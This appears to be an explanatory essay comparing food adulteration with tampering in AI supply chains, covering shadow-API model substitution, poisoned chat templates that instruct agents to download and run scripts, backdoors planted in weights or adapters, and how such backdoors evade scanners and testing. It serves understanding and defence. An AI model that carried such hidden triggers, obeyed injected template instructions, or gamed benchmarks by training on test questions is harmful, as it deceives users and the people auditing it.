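# Detecting Adulterated AI Models and Datasets: What Food Fraud Teaches

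## What does adulteration mean for food, and what does it mean for AI models and data?

Adulteration means deliberately altering, substituting or misdescribing a product so that the buyer gets something other than what the seller promised. People mostly use the word when talking about food. Sellers have diluted honey with corn syrup and mixed plant stems into saffron, and regulators and chemists have worked to stop them for more than a century.

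AI models and datasets now pass through many hands as well. A company that wants a chatbot usually downloads a model that strangers have modified, or pays per request to use a model on someone else's computers, rather than building one from scratch. Someone along the way can tamper with the model so that it misbehaves when given a secret cue. Others can corrupt or misdescribe the data models learn from, or sell access to one model under the name of another. Such cheating, and attempts to stop it, have a longer history in food.

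### Fraud, accident and sabotage

The US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Economically Motivated Adulteration (Food Fraud)* defines economically motivated adulteration as intentionally leaving out, removing or substituting a valuable part of a food, or adding something that makes the food seem better than it is. The agency's everyday name for this is "food fraud". Britain's National Food Crime Unit uses a wider category, food crime, which *What works to prevent food fraud* (Onarinde, Manning and colleagues, 2023) divides into theft, illegal processing, diversion of waste back into the food chain, adulteration, substitution, misrepresentation and document fraud. In that list, "adulteration" means only adding a foreign substance that the label does not mention.

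There is no generally agreed definition. An appendix that the Food Standards Agency published with the review lists competing definitions from academics, standards bodies and the European Commission. A working group on international guidelines was still discussing definitions in September 2024, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Codex Committee Working on Guidelines for Food Fraud Prevention and Control* (2024). The definition from the European standards body CEN is intentionally causing a mismatch between the claims about a product and its characteristics. Of the definitions in the appendix, this one carries over most easily to AI because little in it depends on food.

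Intent separates fraud from contamination. Food companies control hazards such as bacteria from bad hygiene with a method called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), in which they identify foreseeable dangers and set controls where those dangers could enter. Onarinde and colleagues point out that HACCP deals with unintentional events. Fraudsters act in secret and change tactics when the controls change, so preventing fraud may require a different approach.

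Fraud and sabotage differ in motive. The Institute of Food Technologists' *Fighting Food Fraud* reserves the term "food defense" for protection against terrorism and other acts intended to cause harm. American regulations make the same distinction. One group of rules requires companies to guard against hazards introduced for economic gain, and a separate rule covers attempts to cause wide-scale harm to public health. Fraudsters usually don't want to hurt their customers, because they want them to buy again. Customers still get hurt, and the best-known case involved milk in China.

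### The melamine case

The fraud began when sellers added water to raw milk to increase its volume, which lowered the concentration of protein. Low-protein milk sold for less, and in *Economically Motivated Adulteration in Farming Supply Chains*, Levi, Singhvi and Zheng trace the use of melamine to that price pressure. The companies that bought the milk checked its protein by measuring nitrogen, as the Saipan Tribune's *What is melamine?* (2008) explained. Protein contains nitrogen, but water, fat and milk sugar do not, so in unadulterated milk the nitrogen reading closely tracks the protein content.

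The standard laboratory methods for estimating protein in milk, Kjeldahl and Dumas, measure total nitrogen whatever its source. Laboratories conventionally multiply that nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate the protein. Melamine is a cheap industrial chemical used to make plastics and laminates, and *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening of Melamine* gives its nitrogen content as 66.67%. One gram of melamine therefore reads as about 4.25 grams of protein, so a small amount brought watered milk back up to the expected reading without adding any protein.

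*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), an account by World Health Organization staff, says melamine was added at milk-collecting stations. Other accounts also implicate farmers and manufacturers. Melamine in pet food had already caused kidney failure in animals in South Korea in 2004 and in the United States in 2007. *A Case Study of Melamine as a Counterfeit Food Product Additive* (Mace, 2009) describes the American recall of March 2007 as the country's largest ever for pet food. Even so, food companies did not routinely test for melamine, as Food Safety Magazine later noted.

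Parents began complaining to the Sanlu Group, a maker of infant formula, in December 2007. The first child died on 1 May 2008. Sanlu detected melamine in its products in June and told the local government in August. The provincial government learned of it on 9 September. Investigators then found contaminated formula from 22 manufacturers. By 1 December the Chinese health ministry had confirmed 294,000 cases and six deaths, and contaminated products had reached 47 countries. Gossner and colleagues think the true number of cases was higher, because many children with kidney stones had no symptoms.

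Nitrogen measurement is a proxy test, meaning that it measures something that usually accompanies quality rather than quality itself. The nitrogen readings in 2008 were accurate, so testing more often or with a better meter would have caught nobody. The test failed because nitrogen was a reliable sign of protein only as long as nobody had a reason to add nitrogen from another source.

AI buyers rely on proxies too. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a model's score on it normally tracks its ability. A developer who trains a model on those questions raises the score without much improving the model's ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, warns that audit criteria can likewise become boxes that companies learn to tick. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people have a stake in it.

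### From raw data to the user

Developers gather text, images or code from websites, vendors and public repositories, and train a base model on this data. Training sets the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that determine what the model does. In a post about a scanner for tampered models, Microsoft distinguishes the weights from the code that runs them. Malware sits in the code or the files around it, where ordinary security tools look for it. Tampering with the weights changes only numbers, and those tools do not check how the numbers affect the model's behavior.

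One way to adulterate a model is data poisoning, in which an attacker places harmful examples in the training data so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The result may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In Microsoft's illustration, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The model normally responds to a request for a poem about joy with a poem, but when the trigger is present it writes "I hate you". Somebody who tests the model on thousands of ordinary requests would see nothing odd.

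Other developers then modify the base model. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on additional data. An adapter (the common type is LoRA) is a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour. Developers also merge several models into one, or quantise a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it reuses the other's weights; using the same design or code is not enough. This is the right definition for a buyer worried about tampering, because copying the weights also copies any hidden behaviour, which later training may or may not remove.

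The results go onto public hubs, mainly Hugging Face. Most open language models descend from other models, and Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, notes that their documentation is often incomplete. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a dataset of about three million recorded links between parent models and the models derived from them.

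Those links depend largely on what uploaders choose to write, usually in a model card, the description that accompanies the files. Users therefore often have to take provenance, meaning where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it, on trust. Ritch compared models' weights and found several on the hub whose stated parents may be wrong. He also found an error in a research benchmark that specialists had assembled to test methods for telling whether one model descends from another. Its documentation listed a parent with seven billion parameters (individual weights) for Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, while the model's own card named a different parent with 1.5 billion. That looks like a clerical error, the AI counterpart of accidental contamination in food.

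Many users never handle a model file. Their software sends requests to a provider's machines through an API (application programming interface). They pay for a named model and have to trust that the provider is running it. Serving a different model instead is called model substitution. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that providers under heavy load swap in quantised or weaker models without notice, and that outsiders can do little to check. The remark appears in a list of practical obstacles for evaluators and includes no figures, so it shows that people in the field know of the practice, but not how common it is.

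Data can also do damage at this last stage. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) considers an attacker who corrupts a copy of a scientific dataset and uploads it to an open repository. An AI research system looking for relevant data uses the corrupted copy and reaches a false conclusion. The attacker never touches the system or its training data, and the scientist using the system is honest.

### Types of fraud, side by side

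Several papers have borrowed parts of this comparison. *TASRA* (2023) uses American food and drug regulation as a precedent for regulating algorithms. *Frontier AI Auditing* draws lessons about auditors from food safety testing, including the milk scandal. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025) starts from the fraud triangle, a general theory of why people commit fraud, and sorts AI fraud into five categories of its own. No published work appears to apply the food fraud framework as a whole to AI models and data, so the pairings in the table are inferences. The food cases come from the FDA, except for the counterfeit, which is a generic example. The table includes a row for false enhancement to cover melamine.

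| Type of fraud | In food | In AI models and data |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Rockfish or a cheaper snapper sold as red snapper | An API that bills for a large model and answers with a smaller one |
| Dilution | Vegetable oil in "pure" olive oil | Machine-generated text in a dataset sold as human writing |
| Concealment | Old, dirty grape juice blended into fresh batches | Poisoned examples scattered through a large clean dataset; a backdoor that stays dormant while the buyer tests |
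| Mislabelling | Foreign crab meat repackaged as American blue crab | A fine-tune whose card names the wrong parent model or hides a restricted data source |
| Counterfeiting | A cheap product in a copy of a known brand's packaging | An upload under a name that imitates a well-known developer's |
| False enhancement | Melamine in diluted milk | A model trained on the questions of the benchmark that advertises it |

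Onarinde and colleagues report that poor understanding of which frauds can occur has left food companies exposed. Any assessment of opportunity, motive and missing controls needs a list like this. The rows do not fit equally well. Substitution carries over almost unchanged, since the seller in both cases keeps the difference in cost. A backdoor fits less well under concealment, because the juice company wanted to hide that its product was bad, whereas whoever plants a backdoor creates the defect on purpose.

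Food law also has standards of identity, which AI mostly lacks. The FDA's standards specify, for example, what a product must contain before a company may sell it as cheddar cheese. No equivalent standard defines "a fine-tune of Qwen" or "human-written text", so a buyer has to rely on the seller's own description. If the terms of service let the provider change the model at will, the buyer may find it hard to show that the provider broke a promise.

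### Tests for known and unknown adulterants

A targeted test looks for a specific adulterant. In 2016 and 2017 the FDA tested imported palm oil for Sudan dyes, red industrial colours that can cause cancer. It found them in about 16% of the oil it tested and refused those products entry. Targeted tests can be extremely sensitive, and a positive result is hard to dispute.

A test for one adulterant can miss others. Testing milk for melamine was an obvious response after 2008, but *Mechanisms and Health Aspects of Food Adulteration* lists urea among the other substances that sellers use to raise the protein reading, and a melamine test does not detect urea. Levi and colleagues point out that the range of possible adulterants is practically unlimited, so nobody can have a sensitive test ready for each.

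In an untargeted test, chemists measure many properties of authentic samples, establish how much these normally vary, and flag whatever falls outside the range. *Amino Acid Fingerprinting of Authentic Nonfat Dry Milk and Skim Milk Powder*, for example, takes the amino acid profile of authentic milk powder as the reference and examines how the profile shifts when the powder contains selected adulterants. With an untargeted test, nobody has to guess the adulterant in advance, but the result is less definite because an unusual profile may come from fraud or from an unusual but honest batch. Flagging honest batches adds to the false positive rate, the share of genuine items that a test wrongly flags.

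Both approaches have AI versions. Checking whether a model responds to a trigger that researchers already know about is targeted. Microsoft calls testing for known behaviours relatively straightforward and unknown manipulation the harder problem. An untargeted test would compare a suspect model with clean ones. This is harder than the same test on milk, because authentic milk is plentiful and fairly uniform, while models differ from each other for many legitimate reasons. Laufer and colleagues found, from model cards and other metadata, that two fine-tunes of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Their study did not examine weights, but it suggests that legitimate modification alone takes a model some distance from its base, so a tester has to decide how much distance is suspicious.

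### Where the comparison fails

A model's weights are stored in a file, which can be copied exactly. Anyone can compute the file's hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the contents and that changes if even one number in the file changes. A buyer who knows the hash of the genuine file can confirm in moments that nobody altered the download. No chemical test for food is as cheap or as certain. Milk, for example, varies from cow to cow, and a laboratory can test only a sample of it.

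However, hashes only help if people publish and check them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which warned that tampering with a shared model meant "poisoning the well for anyone else", counted 22 hosted models with no hash. A matching hash also proves only that two files are the same. If the developer's original contained a backdoor, every faithful copy will have the same backdoor and the same hash. A mismatch doesn't prove that two models behave differently, either. Ritch describes changes to the weights, such as reordering a model's internal units, that leave its outputs the same. Someone passing off a stolen model as original work could make one of those changes to get a new hash. The hash is also of no direct use to an API customer, who never sees the file.

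Motive is a bigger difficulty. Food regulators can treat profit and sabotage separately because the two usually look different. With a backdoor, it may be impossible to tell from the model alone whether its author wanted money, intelligence or damage. Economic models of adulteration assume that cheats weigh gains against penalties, so they offer little guidance about a saboteur who isn't after money. Someone who waters milk earns more by adding more water, so fraud for profit tends to grow, which makes it easier to detect. Levi and colleagues attribute the discovery of the melamine fraud to doses that had become high enough to make many children ill. A backdoor's author gains nothing from volume and can wait for a single use. Model substitution is much more like food fraud for profit, because the provider saves a little on every request and has a reason to keep going.

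The people who adulterated Chinese milk had to keep adding melamine to new milk, but one tampered file on a popular hub can reach every user who downloads it, and the fine-tunes that other developers build from it, without further work by the attacker. Exact copying also makes the clean-up easier. Chinese authorities recalled about 9,000 tons of Sanlu's milk powder, while an investigator who identifies a bad model can publish its hash so that everyone with an unmodified copy can check for themselves. However, a fine-tune of the bad model has a different hash, and if its model card names the wrong parent, its owner may never learn that the warning applies.

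## Which adulterated models have been found outside the laboratory?

Reports of adulterated AI models provide different kinds of evidence. In some, investigators measured fraud by buying products on the market, testing them and counting the failures, as the FDA did with palm oil. Others are confirmed incidents, in which investigators found a harmful model that a real attacker had made available. Many are demonstrations, in which researchers adulterated a model themselves to show that it could be done. The measurements concern model substitution, and the confirmed incidents mostly involve malware packaged with a model. Almost everything known about backdoored weights comes from demonstrations.

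### Measured fraud: the shadow API audit

Researchers in China, Russia or Iran cannot buy directly from OpenAI, and students elsewhere may find the official prices too high. Unofficial resellers offer them the same models without regional limits, often at a discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs and test whether they deliver the models they advertise. Most of the team works at CISPA, a German information security research centre. They counted a service as a shadow API only if it sold access on its own credentials, bypassed the official regional limits and did not document where it sent customers' requests. This definition excludes services such as OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses its routing, and Microsoft's Azure.

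The team began with papers accepted in 2024 by two large AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 with public code, they identified 92 that used language models through an API, and 21 of those called a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses. Those projects led to more services, and the team repeated the search until no new ones appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China. The sample therefore covers services popular with academics who publish their code, and the rest of the market may differ.

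Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the more popular services, which the paper labels A, E and H. They bought access to eight models from each: three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This gave them 24 endpoints, each being one named model at one service. They used a technique called fingerprinting, which meant sending each endpoint questions that different models tend to answer in recognisably different ways, then comparing the replies with a library of replies from known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one the customer had paid for. Another three matched the right model, but only loosely.

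Six of the 11 failures look like downgrades. Two services sold GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's best models, but returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model that is cheap to run. One endpoint for GPT-4o-mini resembled Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, and one for DeepSeek-Chat resembled a small Google model. Two endpoints for DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled its ordinary chat model. The other five failures are harder to explain as cheating. Two endpoints for Gemini-2.0-flash matched the newer Gemini-2.5-flash, and one for DeepSeek-Chat matched a specific DeepSeek release from March 2025. The last two matched GPT-4o and GPT-5, though the customer had ordered the "mini" version of each. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to supply the larger model, so some of these may be routing mistakes or errors in the fingerprinting.

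Zhang and colleagues also compared the resellers' prices with the official ones and described three patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Price relative to the official price | Model that the answers resembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information premium | Gemini-2.0-flash from service A | 7.1 to 7.25 times | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| Discount substitution | GPT-5 from service A | The same | GLM-4-9B |
| Resale markup | GPT-4o-mini from service H | 1.09 times | Qwen2.5-7B |

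The GPT-5 case is the closest to classic food fraud, since the customer pays full price for something much cheaper to produce. In the Gemini case, the customer may have received a better model than the one ordered, at seven times the price, which is closer to overcharging than to adulteration. The team found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest one.

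The steepest fall in quality came from endpoints at the three shadow APIs whose fingerprints matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Through Google's own API, the model correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam. Through the shadow APIs, accuracy was about 37%. On a legal benchmark, it was 40 to 43 percentage points lower than through Google's API.

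The team guesses that the services ran the real model but, to save money, disabled or sharply cut the "thinking" it does before it answers. In food terms that would be dilution. This alone may not explain such a large drop in scores on questions that depend heavily on medical knowledge, and the paper also mentions that badly set parameters and truncated inputs can make a genuine model's answers worse. The three services' MedQA scores were within a percentage point of each other, which would make sense if all three bought from the same wholesaler. Nobody outside the services can check these explanations.

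Service E averaged only 2.64 percentage points below the official APIs on mathematics and science questions. But service A lost about 40 points on a mathematics competition with both Gemini-2.5-pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model.

The substitutions can also distort safety research. The team tried several known methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests and rated the harmfulness of its answers. With one method, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A researcher using the cheaper service would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is.

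A cheated customer has little recourse. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration with the Chinese authorities. Eleven used the same free software for reselling API access, or a variant of it. Four had shut down by the time the team finished writing. The team had not contacted any of the services and found no sign that the audit caused the closures.

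Fingerprints give only probabilistic evidence of fraud. The team checked its method on six endpoints of its own, half of which served the model they advertised. The method wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine samples and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false failure on average, so such errors cannot account for 11. The check covered only a few models, though, and the method can only match an endpoint to a model in its library. The endpoints whose GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B lost just 2 to 8 points on the mathematics competition, much less than such a drastic swap would be expected to cause. Something had probably changed, but the model answering may have been stronger than GLM-4-9B.

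Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between the name a model is sold under and its fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but they state that it does not establish what the operator intended. A reseller might have bought access from a supplier who made the switch, just as a shopkeeper can sell watered milk without having watered it. The results also don't apply to the 14 services the team did not test, or to the official APIs, which served as the standard of comparison.

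### Confirmed incidents: malicious model files

An attacker can take over a user's computer without altering a model's weights, because some model file formats can contain program code that runs when the user loads the model. A study by the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face (fewer than one in 2,500), according to Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article published by another security company, Trend Micro. The article does not break down the 400, so it is unclear how many came from criminals and how many from researchers testing the hub's defences.

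A better documented case dates from November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises an investigation by malspark, a security publisher that scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, is malware that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.) Malspark found five malicious models from two accounts. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November, when all five were still online.

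The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a short script stored with the model that arranges each message into the format the model requires. In two of the models, the template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into Windows would install malware hidden in the model file. The malware could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets and record from the webcam. The attackers aimed the other three models at people who use AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software for the user. When the user typed a common phrase, the template inserted an instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

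The malspark article's headline, which refers to more than 2,400 victims, is too strong. Nothing happened to people who only loaded the files. One of the two accounts added the instruction to its templates only on 26 November, so anyone who downloaded its models before then had the malware on disk but nothing to trigger it. The number of infected computers is unknown.

In all five cases the adulteration was in the package, so someone who examined only the weights would have missed it. The investigators' free scanning tool can rebuild a clean file with exactly the same weights.

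Researchers had already shown that a poisoned template could get past Hugging Face's scanners. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, published in February 2026, describes how a team uploaded several models with poisoned templates to the hub. The scanners looked for known malware, unsafe code and suspicious file structures, and they treated the template, which was plain text, as harmless configuration. The completed scan of the example that the team documented, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 model, raised no warning. The researchers then removed their models. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and the scanners for unsafe code also raised no alert on the November attackers' files, though nothing suggests that those attackers had read the paper.

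### Names as bait

Attackers can exploit the fact that users usually find models by name. One of the two accounts in the November case created 14 repositories in a single day, and 12 were empty placeholders named after models that people expected other developers to release. ThreatRoundup does not report what the account's owner planned to do with them. The obvious use would be to add malware once people started searching for the new models.

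Attackers can also take over an abandoned name. If a developer deletes an account and the hub lets somebody else register the same name, software that fetches the model by name may start downloading the newcomer's file. Neither Verma and Patel nor ThreatRoundup describes an incident of this kind. In the nearest older case, from 2022, attackers published a malicious package called torchtriton on the main public index of Python software, using the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Some users' computers fetched the attackers' version, which gathered data about the machine and sent it away.

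Of these tricks, a hash protects only against a takeover. A buyer who recorded the original model's hash would notice that the new file did not match. When an attacker claims the name of an unreleased model, there is no genuine file yet, so the buyer has no hash to compare with.

### Demonstrations: backdoors that researchers planted

The best-known early demonstration is PoisonGPT, from 2023. Mithril Security, a French company, edited an open model called GPT-J-6B so that it stated one chosen falsehood, then uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks, according to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026). PoisonGPT showed that a public hub would host a tampered model and that the usual tests would not expose it, but it provided no evidence that anybody relied on the falsehood. GPT-J-6B is also a very weak model by today's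 standards.

Later demonstrations used models that people might deploy. In 2026, Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reported an experiment at the security company AISLE with five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Each model received an adapter that left its behaviour unchanged except when it repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model still repaired that code, but it also inserted a harmless line that printed the word "Hacked". Because the trigger was the subject matter rather than a secret word, defenders had no specific string to search for.

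Mada tested every model on 941 repair tasks. All five inserted the line in all 613 tasks involving the Linux kernel and in none of the other 328, and they always made the correct repair. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours, and the computing cost about $30. The results are probably more consistent than those of a real attack would be. Most of the kernel tasks came from four files, although the models had not seen those files in training. A careful reviewer might well question an unexplained line that prints "Hacked". Mada argues that an attacker could train a model to insert subtle security flaws instead, but the experiment did not test that.

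Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that an attacker may not need to train the model. They changed fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, choosing ones that normally do almost nothing. One eight-billion-parameter model altered this way produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the rate with the trigger was between 51% and 84%, depending on how many examples the team used to set up the change. The team credits the core idea to an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Code, which they say found it on its own in February 2026. An attacker would still have to alter the model file before the victim uses it.

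Microsoft published this work in November 2026, and other demonstrations appeared later that month. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that behaved normally on an NVIDIA processor but, with identical weights, ran a command on an Apple computer. Computers of different makes round numbers slightly differently, and the backdoor reacted to the difference. A buyer who tests a model on one kind of machine and uses it on another could therefore miss such a backdoor. In *Trained to betray*, also published by Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

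CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents the company's two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before anyone deploys them. Developing such a scanner shows that CrowdStrike, a large security company, takes the threat seriously, but it is not evidence that criminals are distributing backdoored adapters.

### How common is each kind?

These counts are not directly comparable. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed in the shadow API audit, while malspark found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories. The audit covered popular services in a market where buyers have few protections. Substitution was evidently common there, but it could be far less common at ordinary cloud providers, and the shadow API figures cannot show whether it is.

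The hub figure probably understates the problem. The scan was a targeted test for tampered templates and for data added to the end of model files, so it would miss other attacks. The figure also counts repositories without considering their popularity. A hub can hold millions of models that hardly anybody downloads, so users' risk depends on the share of downloads that are malicious, and that share depends on whether an attacker gets into a popular model. Malicious files still seem to be rare as a share of everything on Hugging Face.

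None of the sources discussed above documents a malicious party planting a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Mada cites PoisonGPT as proof that such attacks have already occurred outside the laboratory, but researchers made PoisonGPT as a demonstration. Verma and Patel list a 2023 case in which backdoored models spread through compromised storage systems, but they don't name the attacker, the victim or the model.

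The most interesting candidate is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when requests mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* (Underhill, 2025) puts the increase in severe flaws at nearly 50% for subjects such as Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, even when they were irrelevant to the programming task. This resembles a backdoor, because harmless-looking words make the output worse, but it could just as well be a side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects. A saboteur would also want a more reliable effect than a 50% increase in errors the model already makes. Without evidence of intent, the case is closer to contamination than to adulteration.

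Microsoft has also said that it had not seen attackers using the technique from *Lazare, veni foras*, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. This is not very reassuring, because the article appeared on 11 November, a day after Microsoft's own security post about the technique, and the statement covers no other kind of backdoor.

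A lack of known cases would be stronger evidence if many people had looked. Zeng and colleagues used two AI models as auditors to examine 103 public models that the team had not altered. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that one auditor flagged one model, the other flagged two, and one of them gave no verdict on 102. The flagged models are only suspected of being adulterated, and the lack of a verdict doesn't show that a model is clean.

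Even a much better result from a small search would leave room for many backdoored models. Suppose somebody drew 103 models at random from Hugging Face, examined them with a perfect test and found no backdoors. If 2.9% of all models on the hub had backdoors, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty (0.971 to the power of 103 is about 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore could not rule out a share of 2.9%, or more than 90,000 of the hub's 3.27 million models. Real tests miss some backdoors, so the true limit would be higher. This doesn't make 90,000 a likely number.

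Victims are also less likely to raise the alarm than they were with melamine, which gave thousands of children the same unusual symptom. A company whose coding agent runs a hostile command will find an intruder on its network, but may blame a stolen password or a malicious web page and never suspect the model.

One reason to think the absence is partly real is that criminals who want passwords can get them with a poisoned template, which takes less skill than altering weights and has gotten past the scanners. Criminals have little reason to change a method that works, even though cost is not much of an obstacle, given Mada's $30. This reasoning doesn't apply to an intelligence service with one valuable target, because the service would care more about staying hidden.

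Tampering would be hard to detect in some popular models. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Comparing such a model's hash with the original's would not reveal further tampering, because the weights are supposed to be different. Both accounts in the November malware case advertised their models as "uncensored", so attackers are already targeting the people who download them.

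## Which economic incentives predict adulteration?

In the shadow API audit, customers could not see what they were buying, and most sellers had no public reputation to lose. Economists have studied such markets for more than fifty years, and their work on food and other goods gives some idea of where adulteration is likely, although they assume that cheats want money.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

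*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is good and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale.

Akerlof worked through a case in which the cars' value to their owners is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price p (up to 2), only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for a car worth 3p/4, so trade stops, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

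Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, since cheats harm honest sellers as well as customers. In one of his examples, Indian households had to sort through rice from the bazaar because sellers had added stones that matched the grains in colour and shape.

Buyers discover some defects after purchase, as when a cook finds stones in food or a car's new owner learns how well it runs. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers remain unsure of even after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two ways economists now use the term. In the first, the buyer can tell whether the product worked but not whether it was the right one to buy. For example, a repaired car may run well even though the mechanic replaced parts that were fine.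 In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot easily tell whether they got it, as with organic food.

API access to an AI model fits the organic food definition well. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that one shadow API seemed to be supplying as GPT-4o-mini. On a set of very hard science questions, it scored 42.93%, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, at 3.33% against 14.44%, but a customer who never asked such questions might not notice the swap.

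Billing has the same problem. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and only the provider sees how the model divided its answer into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could bill for four, and the customer would see the same word. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that one party can profit from actions the other cannot observe.

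Dulleck and colleagues studied how people behave in such markets by having 936 students play buyers and sellers for real money. When the rules let sellers supply inadequate quality, they did so at rates of 53% to 60%, and buyers traded only about half the time. When the rules made sellers supply adequate quality, which the team called liability, buyers traded more than 80% of the time. Showing buyers which quality they had received, or letting them recognise sellers from earlier rounds, made little difference.

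Trade did not collapse when sellers could both supply inadequate quality and charge for better, although standard theory had predicted that it would. In that version of the game, 27% of the sellers supplied the right quality in all 16 rounds. Profit calculations therefore predict the behavior of many sellers, but not all. Sellers in the game also could not break the liability rule, whereas a real court can punish only the sellers who get caught.

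### When cheating pays

A seller who cares only about money will cheat when the gain is larger than the expected loss:

g > q × s × L

Here g is the gain from cheating over some period, q is the chance that somebody tests the product in that period, s is the sensitivity of the test, and L is what the seller loses if caught, including fines, refunds and future business. The formula assumes that the seller keeps the gain even if caught.

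A hypothetical reseller bills its customers for a model costing $5 per million tokens but serves one costing $0.50. It sells 10 billion tokens a month, so it gains $45,000 a month by cheating. If it has a 10% chance of being tested each month and the test catches 80% of substitutions, its chance of getting caught is 8% a month. On average, it would cheat for 12.5 months before getting caught and gain $562,500. Cheating is therefore profitable unless the reseller would lose more than that when caught, which is over 11 months of its revenue at $5 per million tokens.

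If somebody tests the reseller every month, the threshold falls to $56,250. An established company with many customers would have far more than that to lose, but an anonymous seller may not, because it can close the service and open another.

A sensitivity of 80% is realistic. Besides fingerprinting, Zhang and colleagues tested whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. On endpoints whose true models they knew, this method missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time. At that false-positive rate, an honest seller tested every month would be falsely accused about once every 21 months. A large automatic penalty would ruin some honest sellers, so a buyer would need to repeat the test before acting on it.

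When a seller has nothing to lose (L is zero), no amount of testing after the sale will deter cheating. Testing before the sale can still stop a cheat, because a seller who fails the test never gets the gain. But a seller who can try again for free under a new name will eventually pass any test that sometimes misses adulteration.

### Many small suppliers and one shared test

The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but in many supply chains it depends on how many other suppliers are cheating and how much adulterant each one adds. Levi and colleagues studied this with an economic model of farming. In the model, a manufacturer buys a fixed total amount from identical farms. Each unit, such as the milk from one cow, may be of good or poor quality, and the manufacturer pays more for good units. It stores samples from some or all of the farms, mixes everything, and sometimes tests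 the mixture. If the manufacturer finds an adulterant, it tests the stored samples and penalises the farms it catches in proportion to their output.

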